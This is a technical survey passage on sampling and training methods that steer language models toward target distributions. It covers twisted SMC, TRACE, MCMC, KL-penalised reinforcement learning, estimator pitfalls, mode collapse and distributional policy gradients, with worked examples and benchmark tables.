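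Computing ψ* exactly is usually infeasible, so in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues approximate it with a neural network ψ, which they call a twist function. Their contrastive training raises ψ on prefixes of outputs drawn approximately from the target and lowers it on prefixes that the current ψ makes too common. The learned ψ can guide resampling, token choice, or both. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that a separate twist network adds a second forward pass for every token.

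A twist function can look accurate across prompts and still be useless for resampling, which only compares particles that share a prompt. *LatticeSMC* (2026) describes a learned predictor that explained 90% of the variation in future reward across prompts. But among particles for the same prompt, its predictions correlated with those of a near-ideal predictor at −0.04 after the first chunk of output and 0.35 after the second. The predictor had mostly learned which prompts were easy. Developers should therefore measure accuracy within prompts.

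### The bias from using few particles

SMC is exact only as the number of particles N goes to infinity. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) attributes a bias of order 1/N to dividing by the sum of the weights, which is random. With few particles, SMC can also distort the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the base model, even when their final scores are equal, because it tends to drop the output whose early prefixes ψ scored too low.

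The number of particles needed depends on both ψ and the proposal. According to *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026), one particle can be enough with the best proposal and an accurate enough look-ahead, while using the base model as the proposal can require many more. But the best proposal takes more compute per token because it evaluates the look-ahead for many candidate tokens.

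*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) includes a version of SMC with a final rejection step. At each token, the algorithm computes the particles' average weight update. It multiplies these averages together and accepts the run with probability proportional to the product, capped at 1. Otherwise it starts again. Runs stuck with poor prefixes have low averages, so the algorithm rejects them more often, which offsets the bias.

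Resampling also leaves many particles with the same early text, so anyone who needs several independent outputs should run SMC several times and take one from each run.

### Accuracy and compute in practice

Loula and colleagues tested SMC on four tasks, with Llama 3 70B for data science and Llama 3.1 8B for the other three. Besides grammars, they used checks too slow to apply to every possible token, such as running a partial program to look for errors. These checks return yes or no, so the target is the filtered model, but the algorithm is the same for graded scores. The table gives results with ten particles. Molecules are scored on how drug-like they are.

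| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.3% | 13.2% | 21.3% | 53.1% |
| Masking | 8.6% | 18.9% | not used | 55.9% |
| Masking with weight correction | 8.3% | 22.8% | not used | 59.7% |
| Importance resampling with slow checks | 25.7% | 40.4% | 34.6% | 61.8% |
| SMC with slow checks | 41.9% | 57.7% | 40.7% | 62.0% |

The last two methods use the same information, so the difference between them is due to resampling during generation. That difference is large for planning goals and molecules but negligible for SQL. On planning goals, 50 particles raised SMC's accuracy to 61.1%, compared with 39.3% for importance resampling. On the other three tasks, five SMC particles did about as well as or better than 50 importance samples.

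Ten particles require roughly ten times as much generation as one output, although they can run in parallel. The slow checks added between 0.3 and 31 milliseconds per token. Even so, a small model with SMC can take less compute than a larger model. On data science, an 8-billion-parameter model with SMC scored 28.5%, ahead of the unassisted 70-billion-parameter model.

Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method came to the target distribution on one representative problem per task. Samples drawn without the weight correction were further from the target on all four problems. Resampling brought the samples closer on planning goals and data science, two of the tasks where it improved accuracy.

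### Lightweight look-ahead with TRACE

TRACE is a cheaper method, which Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck introduced in *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025). It uses a hidden Markov model for look-ahead, as the method of Dang and colleagues does for grammars, but targets properties such as non-toxicity. The hidden Markov model estimates c, the probability that the text will turn out non-toxic if it continues from a given prefix. TRACE then multiplies the base model's probability for each token by

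c′ = c^α / ( c^α + (1 − c)^α ),

and rescales. A larger α gives stronger guidance. Suppose one token leads to c = 0.8 and another to c = 0.2. At α = 1, TRACE multiplies the odds of the first over the second by 4, and at α = 3 by 64.

If the hidden Markov model matched the base model perfectly, α = 1 would reweight each complete text by its probability of being non-toxic, which is a tilt with the logarithm of that probability as the score. Other values of α change the estimate at every token, so they generally don't produce a tilt even with perfect look-ahead. TRACE also has no particles or weights to correct errors from imperfect look-ahead.

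In *The Pitfalls of Maximum Likelihood Training of TPMs for Controllable Language Generation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues show how much these errors matter. They steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text using the original TRACE model, which is trained to predict text as accurately as possible. Raising α from 1 to 5 increased perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, from 37 to 207. In one example, TRACE suppressed the natural word "arena" because the hidden Markov model assigned a high probability to "of bloodshed" coming next and too low a probability to harmless continuations. The hidden Markov model also scored ending the text as completely safe, so TRACE often stopped early.

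Liu and colleagues fixed much of this by training the hidden Markov model to match the base model's probabilities. With this change, perplexity at α = 3 was about 27 and toxicity remained competitive. The share of outputs with three words or fewer fell from 6.5% to 0.3% or 0.5%, depending on the training objective.

### MCMC and replica exchange

Markov chain Monte Carlo can target the tilt by repeatedly revising a finished output. If each proposal y′ is a completely new output from the base model, the base probabilities cancel, and the acceptance probability is

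min( 1, exp( λ(r(y′) − r(y)) ) ).

For the stories with e^λ = 2.13, the chain always accepts a move from dull to gripping and accepts the reverse move 22% of the time. Eikema and colleagues warn that such chains give no concrete sign of whether they have run long enough.

Some methods choose revisions using gradients, which indicate how small changes to the text's numerical representation would affect the score. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) shows that three earlier samplers of this type converge to the wrong distribution because they treat words as points in a continuous space. Adding a correct acceptance step generally produced more fluent text that followed the constraints better.

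*Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in revising only the end of an output. The chain rarely accepts large revisions, while small ones explore slowly. The paper's alternative, replica exchange, keeps partial outputs of many lengths at once. It repeatedly picks two neighbours, extends the shorter by one chunk and cuts one chunk from the longer. If the base model writes the new chunk, the acceptance probability is min(1, exp(λ(Δnew − Δold))), where Δnew is the score the new chunk adds and Δold is the score the removed chunk had added. Good beginnings can thus get new endings without the algorithm regenerating the whole output.

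### Power sampling does not preserve ratios

He and colleagues tested these algorithms mainly on the power distribution, which is proportional to a(y)^k with k greater than 1. This distribution needs no external score, because it makes already likely outputs more likely. It is a tilt with score ln a(y) and strength k − 1, so it changes the ratio between any two outputs with different base probabilities. In the five-output example, k = 4 raises the ratio of output 2 to output 1 from 2.2 to 23. It also lowers the pass rate from 50% to 31%, because the two failing outputs have the highest base probabilities.

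Lowering a model's temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Suppose an answer begins with A 60% of the time, followed by one of six equally likely endings, or with B 40% of the time, followed by a single ending. With k = 4, answers sampled at low temperature begin with A 84% of the time. Under the power distribution, they begin with B 98% of the time, because the B answer is four times as likely as each A answer in the original model.

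Karan and Du used MCMC to sample from the power distribution in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), and reported single-try accuracy on reasoning tasks similar to that of a model trained with reinforcement learning. The method is slow because, with a typical setting of 16 blocks and 10 revisions per block, it generates roughly 40 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by revising mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses SMC instead, which runs 7 to 40 times faster than MCMC and matched or exceeded its accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons.

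On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, He and colleagues compared the methods using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Low-temperature sampling scored 68.5%, replica exchange 74.6% and SMC 77.0%. SMC used 15 samples, and replica exchange had an equal budget. Choosing the most likely of N answers did about as well as SMC and better than replica exchange. Sampling the whole distribution is more useful when the user wants several different answers. SMC's final particles were mostly similar to one another, so as the number of answers increased, replica exchange eventually found a correct answer to more of the problems than SMC did.

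The gains do not extend to every task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied power sampling with k = 4 to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 problems but stayed at 10.0% on those from 2022 to 2024. Taking the most likely token at each step scored 13.3% on the 2025 problems and 11.1% on the earlier ones. Power sampling also raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. A variant that applied MCMC only at selected positions solved 24% of the 120 problems at least once in 16 tries, compared with 30% for ordinary sampling.

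## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Sampling methods need extra computation for every output. Reinforcement learning instead does most of the work in advance, by changing the model's weights. At each step, the software draws outputs from the current model π, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make outputs with above-average scores more likely. To keep π close to the base model a, developers usually maximise the KL-penalised objective described earlier:

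J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ a).

Here E_π[r] is the average score of π's outputs. Dymetman traces the use of this objective in language models to 2019 work by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues.

### The objective as distribution matching

Let p be the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β, so that ln p(y) = ln a(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ p) = KL(π ‖ a) − E_π[r]/β + ln Z.

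The first two terms on the right add up to −J(π)/β, and therefore

J(π) = β( ln Z − KL(π ‖ p) ).

Since Z does not depend on π, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ p), and p is the unique maximiser. If the model can represent only some distributions, the best of these has the smallest KL(π ‖ p). Tomasz Korbak and colleagues set out this result for language models in 2022. KL-penalised training is thus a way of matching a target distribution. If training reaches p exactly, outputs with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model, whatever the value of β.

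The table applies the objective to the earlier example with five outputs, three of which pass. At β = 0.455, the target is the soft version with a 90% pass rate.

| Distribution | J with no penalty | J at β = 0.455 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Soft version | 0.90 | 0.733 | 0.896 |
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.685 | 0.993 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.98 | 0.423 | 0.968 |
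| Always output 1 | 1.00 | −0.048 | 0.977 |

At β = 0.455, a model that always gives output 1 scores worse than the untrained model. It beats the soft version at any β below about 0.052, and at β = 0.01 it comes within 0.016 of the filtered model. With no penalty, it ties with the filtered model.

### Training without the penalty

With β = 0 and a yes-or-no verifier, every distribution that always passes has the maximum score. Which one a model ends up with depends on how training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised model with one adjustable number per outcome. Under continuous gradient ascent, the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes according to

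d/dt ln(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − πⱼ(rⱼ − r̄),

where r̄ is the current average score. If two outcomes have the same above-average score, the more likely one gets the larger push, because the model samples it more often.

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.4. The filtered model would keep the ratio between the correct answers at 2, but solving the equations shows that training raises it to 3.2 by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and to about 8 at 99%. The ratio keeps growing after that, but more and more slowly as wrong answers disappear.

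In the idealised setting of Sinha and colleagues, a KL penalty moves the optimum to the tilted distribution, where the ratio is 2, and pulls the ratio back whenever training pushes it away. They therefore understate the penalty's effect in that setting when they conclude that it merely opposes collapse, which they consider unavoidable if training maximises the average score.

### When the model cannot represent the target

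A real model may be unable to match the tilted distribution, because the correct next-token probabilities depend on how likely each prefix is to lead to a valid output, which is often infeasible to compute. Dymetman notes that for some simple verifiers, no standard language model can match the filtered model exactly. Always writing the same passing output is much easier, since the model only has to memorise one sequence. He argues that training tends toward such concentrated models when β is small, because the pass rate then dominates the objective.

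He demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible sequences. About 35% of the base model's samples pass. In the model he trains, each token depends only on the one before it, so the first token cannot directly affect the third. With so few sequences, he can compute J and its gradient exactly, which rules out sampling noise as a cause of collapse.

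| λ | β | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.1 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

At λ = 5, three of the nine passing sequences together have 97% of the probability, and at λ = 10 a single sequence has 97%. For large λ, the total variation distance from the filtered model is about 0.67. A different setting of the same restricted model reduces this distance to about 0.37, but its sequences pass much less often. The pattern recurred with eight random base models.

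Part of this loss is unavoidable for the restricted model. To pass every time, its second token must determine the first, so it can write at most three different sequences. But it could still divide its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in their base proportions. That mixture would always pass, and its distance from the filtered model would be about 0.49. At every β, it would also have a higher J than always writing 000, because its KL divergence from the base model is smaller.

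The final collapse from three sequences to one is therefore a failure to find the best model available. Dymetman saw the same failure in a larger model that could represent the filtered model exactly. At large λ, gradient ascent still collapsed when started from the base model, but much less when started from a solution for a moderate λ. Lowering β in stages may therefore help, although he did not pursue the idea further.

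### Measuring the loss with pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent outputs is correct. If a single output is correct with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k,

and a benchmark reports the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary single-try accuracy. Pass@256 mostly measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a verifier for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The last 15 passes therefore barely improved single-try accuracy, and the model could no longer solve some problems within 256 tries that it could solve before.

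They attribute the decline to updates on problems the model can already solve. Training draws eight outputs per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Over the course of training, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of its eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%.

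Yang Yue and colleagues argued from similar declines in 2025 that reinforcement learning does not extend what a model can solve. Chen and colleagues reply that a falling average can hide gains. Some problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. When they updated the model only on problems with no correct output among the eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the usual choice of training problems contributes to the decline.

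Neither the pass rate nor pass@k shows whether a model always solves a problem in the same way. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) therefore compares the correct solutions with each other. It trains a Qwen 2.5 model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that scores each output relative to others for the same prompt. After training, three measures of diversity among correct solutions fell on all six mathematics benchmarks, with one falling from 0.59 to 0.38 on grade-school problems.

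Concentration can eventually reduce accuracy too. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty (a symmetric relative of KL). In all five cases, accuracy on competition mathematics rose and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative solution strategies, and prove that no fixed penalty can always prevent that loss. If one strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on that strategy.

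This theorem treats each strategy as a single option with its own reward. The exact tilt over individual outputs is much gentler when the reward comes from a yes-or-no verifier. If one method succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by at most 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The ideal target therefore keeps both methods, and the collapse of penalised runs probably comes from how training approaches that target. Errors in the penalty are one possible cause.

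### Errors in estimating the penalty

During training, the software estimates the KL divergence from the outputs it draws. For each token, let u be the probability under the base model divided by the probability under the current model. The common estimators are

- K1 = −ln u
- K2 = ½ (ln u)²
- K3 = u − 1 − ln u

K1 and K3 both average to the correct KL divergence over the current model's outputs, because u − 1 averages to zero. Developers often prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample.

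A correct estimate of the KL divergence can still produce a wrong gradient. Changing the model's weights changes both the estimate for each output and the probability of drawing that output. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the first change. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in a number of open-source projects and papers.

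When K1 is mistakenly put in the loss, it has no average effect, however large β is, and only adds noise. Suppose the model gives one token probability 0.9 and another 0.1, and a single weight sets the log-odds between them. Increasing the weight raises the first token's log-probability at a rate of 0.1 and lowers the second's at a rate of 0.9. Averaged over tokens drawn from the model, the change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

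The alternative is to subtract β times the estimate from each output's score and treat the result as an ordinary reward. With K1, this gives the correct gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the four combinations of K1 and K3 by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics.

| Estimator | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
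|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | that of KL(π ‖ a), as intended | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 | reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | loss | that of KL(a ‖ π) at each token | stable |

GRPO popularised the last combination. Many developers who believe they are penalising KL(π ‖ a) are therefore penalising something close to KL(a ‖ π), with the two distributions in the opposite order. As *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows, a penalty on KL(a ‖ π) over whole outputs has the optimum

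β a(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Outputs with equal scores still keep their base ratios, but the same β gives a different strength. At a base rate of 10%, a β of 0.228 yields a pass rate of 90% under the intended penalty and about 80% under this one. GRPO's version works token by token on text that the current model has written, so it only approximates this optimum.

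K1 in the reward also gave better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on university science questions it had not trained on. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% and 4%. According to *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), putting K2 in the loss, computed for the whole output, is also sound. Its gradient is unbiased and kept training stable in that paper's experiments.

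All these results assume that the outputs come from the current model. Large training runs often use outputs from a slightly older version to avoid waiting for new ones. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's KL term lacks the weights needed to correct for this. The paper's corrected algorithm scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on competition mathematics. The algorithm also limits extreme weights in a new way, so the correction may not explain the whole improvement.

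### The case for dropping the penalty

Many recent training recipes set β to zero. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several that performed better that way. In its own experiments on mathematics, a smaller β gave higher accuracy and more stable training, though the penalty generally pulled toward a sharpened version of the base model. Shah and colleagues used a penalty that pulled toward the ordinary base model and also found that accuracy fell as β rose. Some developers argue that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning, which can differ greatly from what the base model would write.

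An exact verifier removes one of the main reasons for a KL penalty, because the model has no flawed score to exploit. Mittal and colleagues note that the penalty has attracted most interest for tasks without such a verifier, although some large-scale training recipes for reasoning models keep it.

However, these comparisons mostly measure single-try accuracy, and a model can do well on that while losing most of its alternative solutions. They support dropping the penalty when any correct answer will do, but give little reason to drop it when the distribution over correct answers matters. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty also stabilised training on outdated outputs in cases where unpenalised training was unstable.

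### Flattening the distribution instead

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* objects to the target distribution itself, since even a model that matches it perfectly may be less diverse than its developer wants. At every β, tilting preserves the base model's probability ratios between equally rewarded answers, so a good answer that was unlikely under the base model remains less likely than equally good, more common ones.

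The proposed remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), gives unlikely good answers a bonus:

1. Choose a threshold that separates good outputs from the rest.
2. In each batch, find the good output z to which the base model assigns the highest probability. This is the anchor.
3. Replace the reward of every good output y with r(z) + β( ln a(z) − ln a(y) ).
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

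With a fixed anchor, substituting the new reward into the tilt formula cancels a(y). Every good output then has the same weight, a(z) exp(r(z)/β), so they are all equally likely under the new target. In the five-output example at β = 0.455, output 2 is the anchor, and outputs 1 and 3 get bonuses of 0.36 and 0.09. The new target gives each of the three passing outputs a probability of about 31% and each failing one about 4%.

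GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by asking a small Qwen model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarding both answers equally. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one of the runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The target for the ordinary runs would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so their collapse was a training failure. MARA helped with both this failure and the flaw in the target.

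On open-ended chat, one version of MARA averaged 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, and scored 1.60 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve. In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found 4% more candidates on one task at the lower of two quality thresholds, but broader measures of chemical variety stayed about the same.

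Making all good strings equally likely is a questionable aim for long text. A correct solution followed by an irrelevant paragraph may still count as good, and there are far more such strings than concise solutions. MARA also gives these padded strings larger bonuses, because the base model assigns them lower probability. Its aim is easier to justify when each string is a distinct answer, such as a single number.

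### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues flatten the distribution over outcomes, such as final answers, rather than over strings. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each output's reward by the current probability of its outcome. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes get from being sampled more often. In the idealised model, training converges to outcome probabilities proportional to reward, so equally rewarded outcomes become equally likely.

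In practice, the software estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency among the outputs for one prompt. Suppose answers A and B are both correct, and six of eight outputs give A while two give B. Each A gets a reward of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B gets 1/0.25 = 4, so the rewards for each answer total 8. To avoid extreme rewards, the software never divides by less than a chosen minimum.

HypoSpace is a benchmark whose puzzles have several known valid answers. The table shows the share of those answers that each method recovered.

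| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for genetic data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the method works only if outcomes can recur within a group. If the software treated every story as its own outcome, all eight in a group would have frequency 1/8, and the scaling would multiply every reward by the same number. On the first task, recovery also ranged from 18% to 44% across group sizes and minimum probabilities, without a consistent trend.

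Making probability proportional to reward can also give poor outcomes too much probability when scores are graded. Ten poor outcomes with a reward of 0.1 each would together be as likely as one excellent outcome with a reward of 1. The method does not preserve variety within an outcome either. In a test on a grid, the model reached both goals about equally often but used only a few of the possible paths to each.

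### When to preserve and when to flatten

Preserving the base model's ratios makes sense when they carry useful information, such as which phrasings are natural, how opinions divide, or how confident the model is. Flattening them is better when the base model's probabilities for valid answers reflect familiarity more than merit, as they may in a search for new molecules or hypotheses. Flattening is also right when the prompt specifies a uniform draw.

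A developer who can sort outputs into groups can do both, by using Jeffrey's rule to flatten the shares of the groups and preserve the ratios within them. To make this the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, we give every output in group E the reward

β ln( q(E) / a(E) ),

where a(E) is the group's base share and q(E) is its wanted share. Suppose the base model answers 1 in 60% of outputs, 2 in 20%, and something invalid in 20%, and the developer wants 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%. At β = 0.1, the rewards are −0.019, 0.091 and −0.300.

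This requires an estimate of a(E) from base samples, so it cannot help with answers too rare to appear in them.

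## Training toward an explicit target distribution

KL-penalised reinforcement learning targets the tilted distribution and always measures distance from it by the reverse KL divergence. Another family of training methods lets the developer specify a target p and separately choose the divergence between p and the model π that training will reduce. The target can be the filtered model, and the divergence can be one that heavily penalises losing valid outputs.

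### The distributional policy gradient

The earliest of these methods minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p ‖ π). Only the term −Σ p(y) ln π(y) depends on the model, so the gradient is −Σ p(y) ∇ ln π(y), where ∇ ln π(y) is the direction in which to change the weights to make y more likely. We usually can't sample from p, but we can sample from π and correct for the difference:

∇ KL(p ‖ π) = −E_π[ ( p(y)/π(y) − 1 ) ∇ ln π(y) ].

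Subtracting 1 doesn't change the average gradient, because ∇ ln π(y) averages to zero over the model's own outputs. Training therefore samples outputs from the current model and raises or lowers the probability of each in proportion to p(y)/π(y) − 1. This weight is positive for outputs the model produces too rarely, negative for those it produces too often, and zero where the model's probability matches the target.

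In the five-output example, the filtered model is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). At the start of training, the weights are +1 for every passing output and −1 for every failing one, as in reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. If the model drifts to (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01), the weights become 3, 7.8, −0.59, −1 and −1. The update then makes output 3 less likely, even though it passes. A pass/fail reward would still give output 3 the same weight as outputs 1 and 2.

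Parshakova and colleagues proposed this algorithm, the distributional policy gradient (DPG), in 2019. A year later, Khalifa and colleagues used it to steer GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with an addition that speeds it up:

1. Start with the trained model π and a separate sampling model q both equal to the base model.
2. Draw outputs from q and raise the log-probability of each under π in proportion to P(y)/q(y), where P is the target without its normalising constant Z.
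3. Estimate whether π is now closer to the target than q is. If so, replace q with a copy of π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Leaving out Z only rescales the training updates. The replacement in step 3 matters when few base outputs meet the requirement, because most early samples then contribute little to training. The experiments covered pointwise constraints, such as including the word "amazing", and distributional ones, such as the gender balance of the biographies described earlier. Khalifa and colleagues reported that their method balanced meeting the constraint and staying close to GPT-2 better than the methods they compared it with.

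If training reaches the tilted or filtered target, it sets each group's share and preserves the base model's ratios within each group, but in practice training only approximates the target.

### Covering the target or concentrating on it

If a model can match the target exactly, every divergence has the same optimum. Kim and colleagues prove that an exact match is not always possible. Suppose a base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a verifier checks the solution. If only correct solutions are kept, a puzzle has positive probability only if it has a solution. A next-token model that matched this filtered distribution could therefore be used to tell which puzzles are solvable. For some types of puzzle, doing so quickly would contradict the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP.

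When the trained model cannot match the target distribution exactly, the choice of divergence determines how it approximates it. Suppose outputs have two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the base model gives all four strings equal probability. An output passes if its tokens match, so the target, which is the base model filtered to passing outputs, gives 00 and 11 probability 1/2 each. A trained model that must choose its two tokens independently cannot represent this distribution.

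Forward KL is infinite if the model never produces one of the valid strings. Minimizing it makes each token 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the model covers both valid strings but produces an invalid one half the time. Reverse KL is infinite if the model ever produces an invalid string, so minimizing it makes the model write 00 every time or 11 every time, which leaves out half of the target distribution.

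### α-DPG

In 2023, Dongyoung Go and colleagues introduced f-DPG, which extends DPG to a wide class of divergences called f-divergences. These have the form Σ p(y) f(π(y)/p(y)), where f is convex with f(1) = 0. Training gives each output the pseudo-reward −f′(π(y)/p(y)) and otherwise proceeds like reinforcement learning. It is called a pseudo-reward because it depends on the current model as well as the output.

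Kruszewski and colleagues use this to move between the two directions of KL. Their method, α-DPG, has a setting α that gives forward KL at 0 and approaches reverse KL at 1. Up to a constant factor, which they drop, the pseudo-reward is

min( ( p(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1, M ),

where M = 10 stops a few outputs from dominating an update. The table shows how α changes the reward.

| Output | p(y)/π(y) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
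|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the verifier | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Passes, four times too common | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| Passes, at its target probability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes, four times too rare | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Passes, a hundred times too rare | 100 | 10 (clipped from 99) | 9 | 0.005 |

At α = 0.999, all valid outputs get almost the same reward, so training is nearly the same as reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. At lower α, rare valid outputs get a larger boost. In the two-token example, the optimum covers both valid strings when α is below 0.5 and collapses onto one when α is above 0.5.

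Without clipping, training was unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. But with clipping at α = 0, every valid output with less than one eleventh of its target probability gets the same reward, so the correction stops growing as an output's probability falls further below the target.

The formula also requires Z, which for the filtered model is the base rate. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z for each problem by averaging a(y)v(y)/π(y) over the four outputs drawn for the update, and they set a minimum of 0.0001 for the estimate. The estimate is crude because, if only one of the four outputs passes, its estimated p(y)/π(y) is 4 however far the model has moved, unless the minimum applies. Outputs that have become too common can therefore be identified only by comparing several correct outputs. Even so, computing Z in advance from 128 base samples gave no clear improvement.

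### Results on theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used 10,000 solvable problems, keeping 200 of them for testing.

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
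| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with extra credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

A low α gave the best pass@256 of any method tested, and a high α matched reinforcement learning on pass@1. The model trained with α = 0.25 solved 15 more problems than the one trained with unpenalised GRPO, but only four more than the starting model, and each problem counts for half a percentage point. GRPO with a strong KL penalty came within 1.5 points of α = 0.25 on both measures. The trade-off between pass@1 and pass@256 is therefore the clearest result, and α-DPG has only a small advantage over a well-chosen penalty.

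Unpenalised GRPO also made the proofs less varied. The entropy of the lemmas they used fell from 4.1 to 2.6 nats, and on one problem all 16 sampled proofs were identical. With α = 0.25, only three problems went from solvable to unsolved. This shows that the model kept most of its solutions, but it doesn't measure whether their relative probabilities stayed the same.

It is still unclear whether α has its effect because the divergences have different optima when the model can't match the target, or because they lead training along different paths. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at high α throughout, the path would matter. They have tested α-DPG only on Lean with this one model.

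### Adding rejection to a trained model

A model trained with forward KL covers the target but still produces some outputs that fail the verifier. Fine-tuning can't remove them completely, because it never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. Kim and colleagues therefore combine training with rejection in a method called GUARD. They train a model a′ toward the filtered model g, then draw from a′ until an output passes.

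If R is the share of a′'s outputs that pass, and g′ is the distribution after rejection, then

KL(g ‖ a′) = KL(g ‖ g′) + ln(1/R).

The left side is the forward KL divergence that DPG minimises. The first term on the right measures how far the final outputs are from the filtered model, and the second measures how much sampling they require. Neither term can be negative, so reducing KL(g ‖ a′) lowers the upper limit on each.

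In the two-token example, half the outputs of the model trained with forward KL pass the filter, and all of its divergence, ln 2, comes from the second term. Applying rejection to this model gives exactly the filtered model and takes two draws per output on average. Rejection can't correct the model trained with reverse KL, because that model gives one of the valid strings zero probability.

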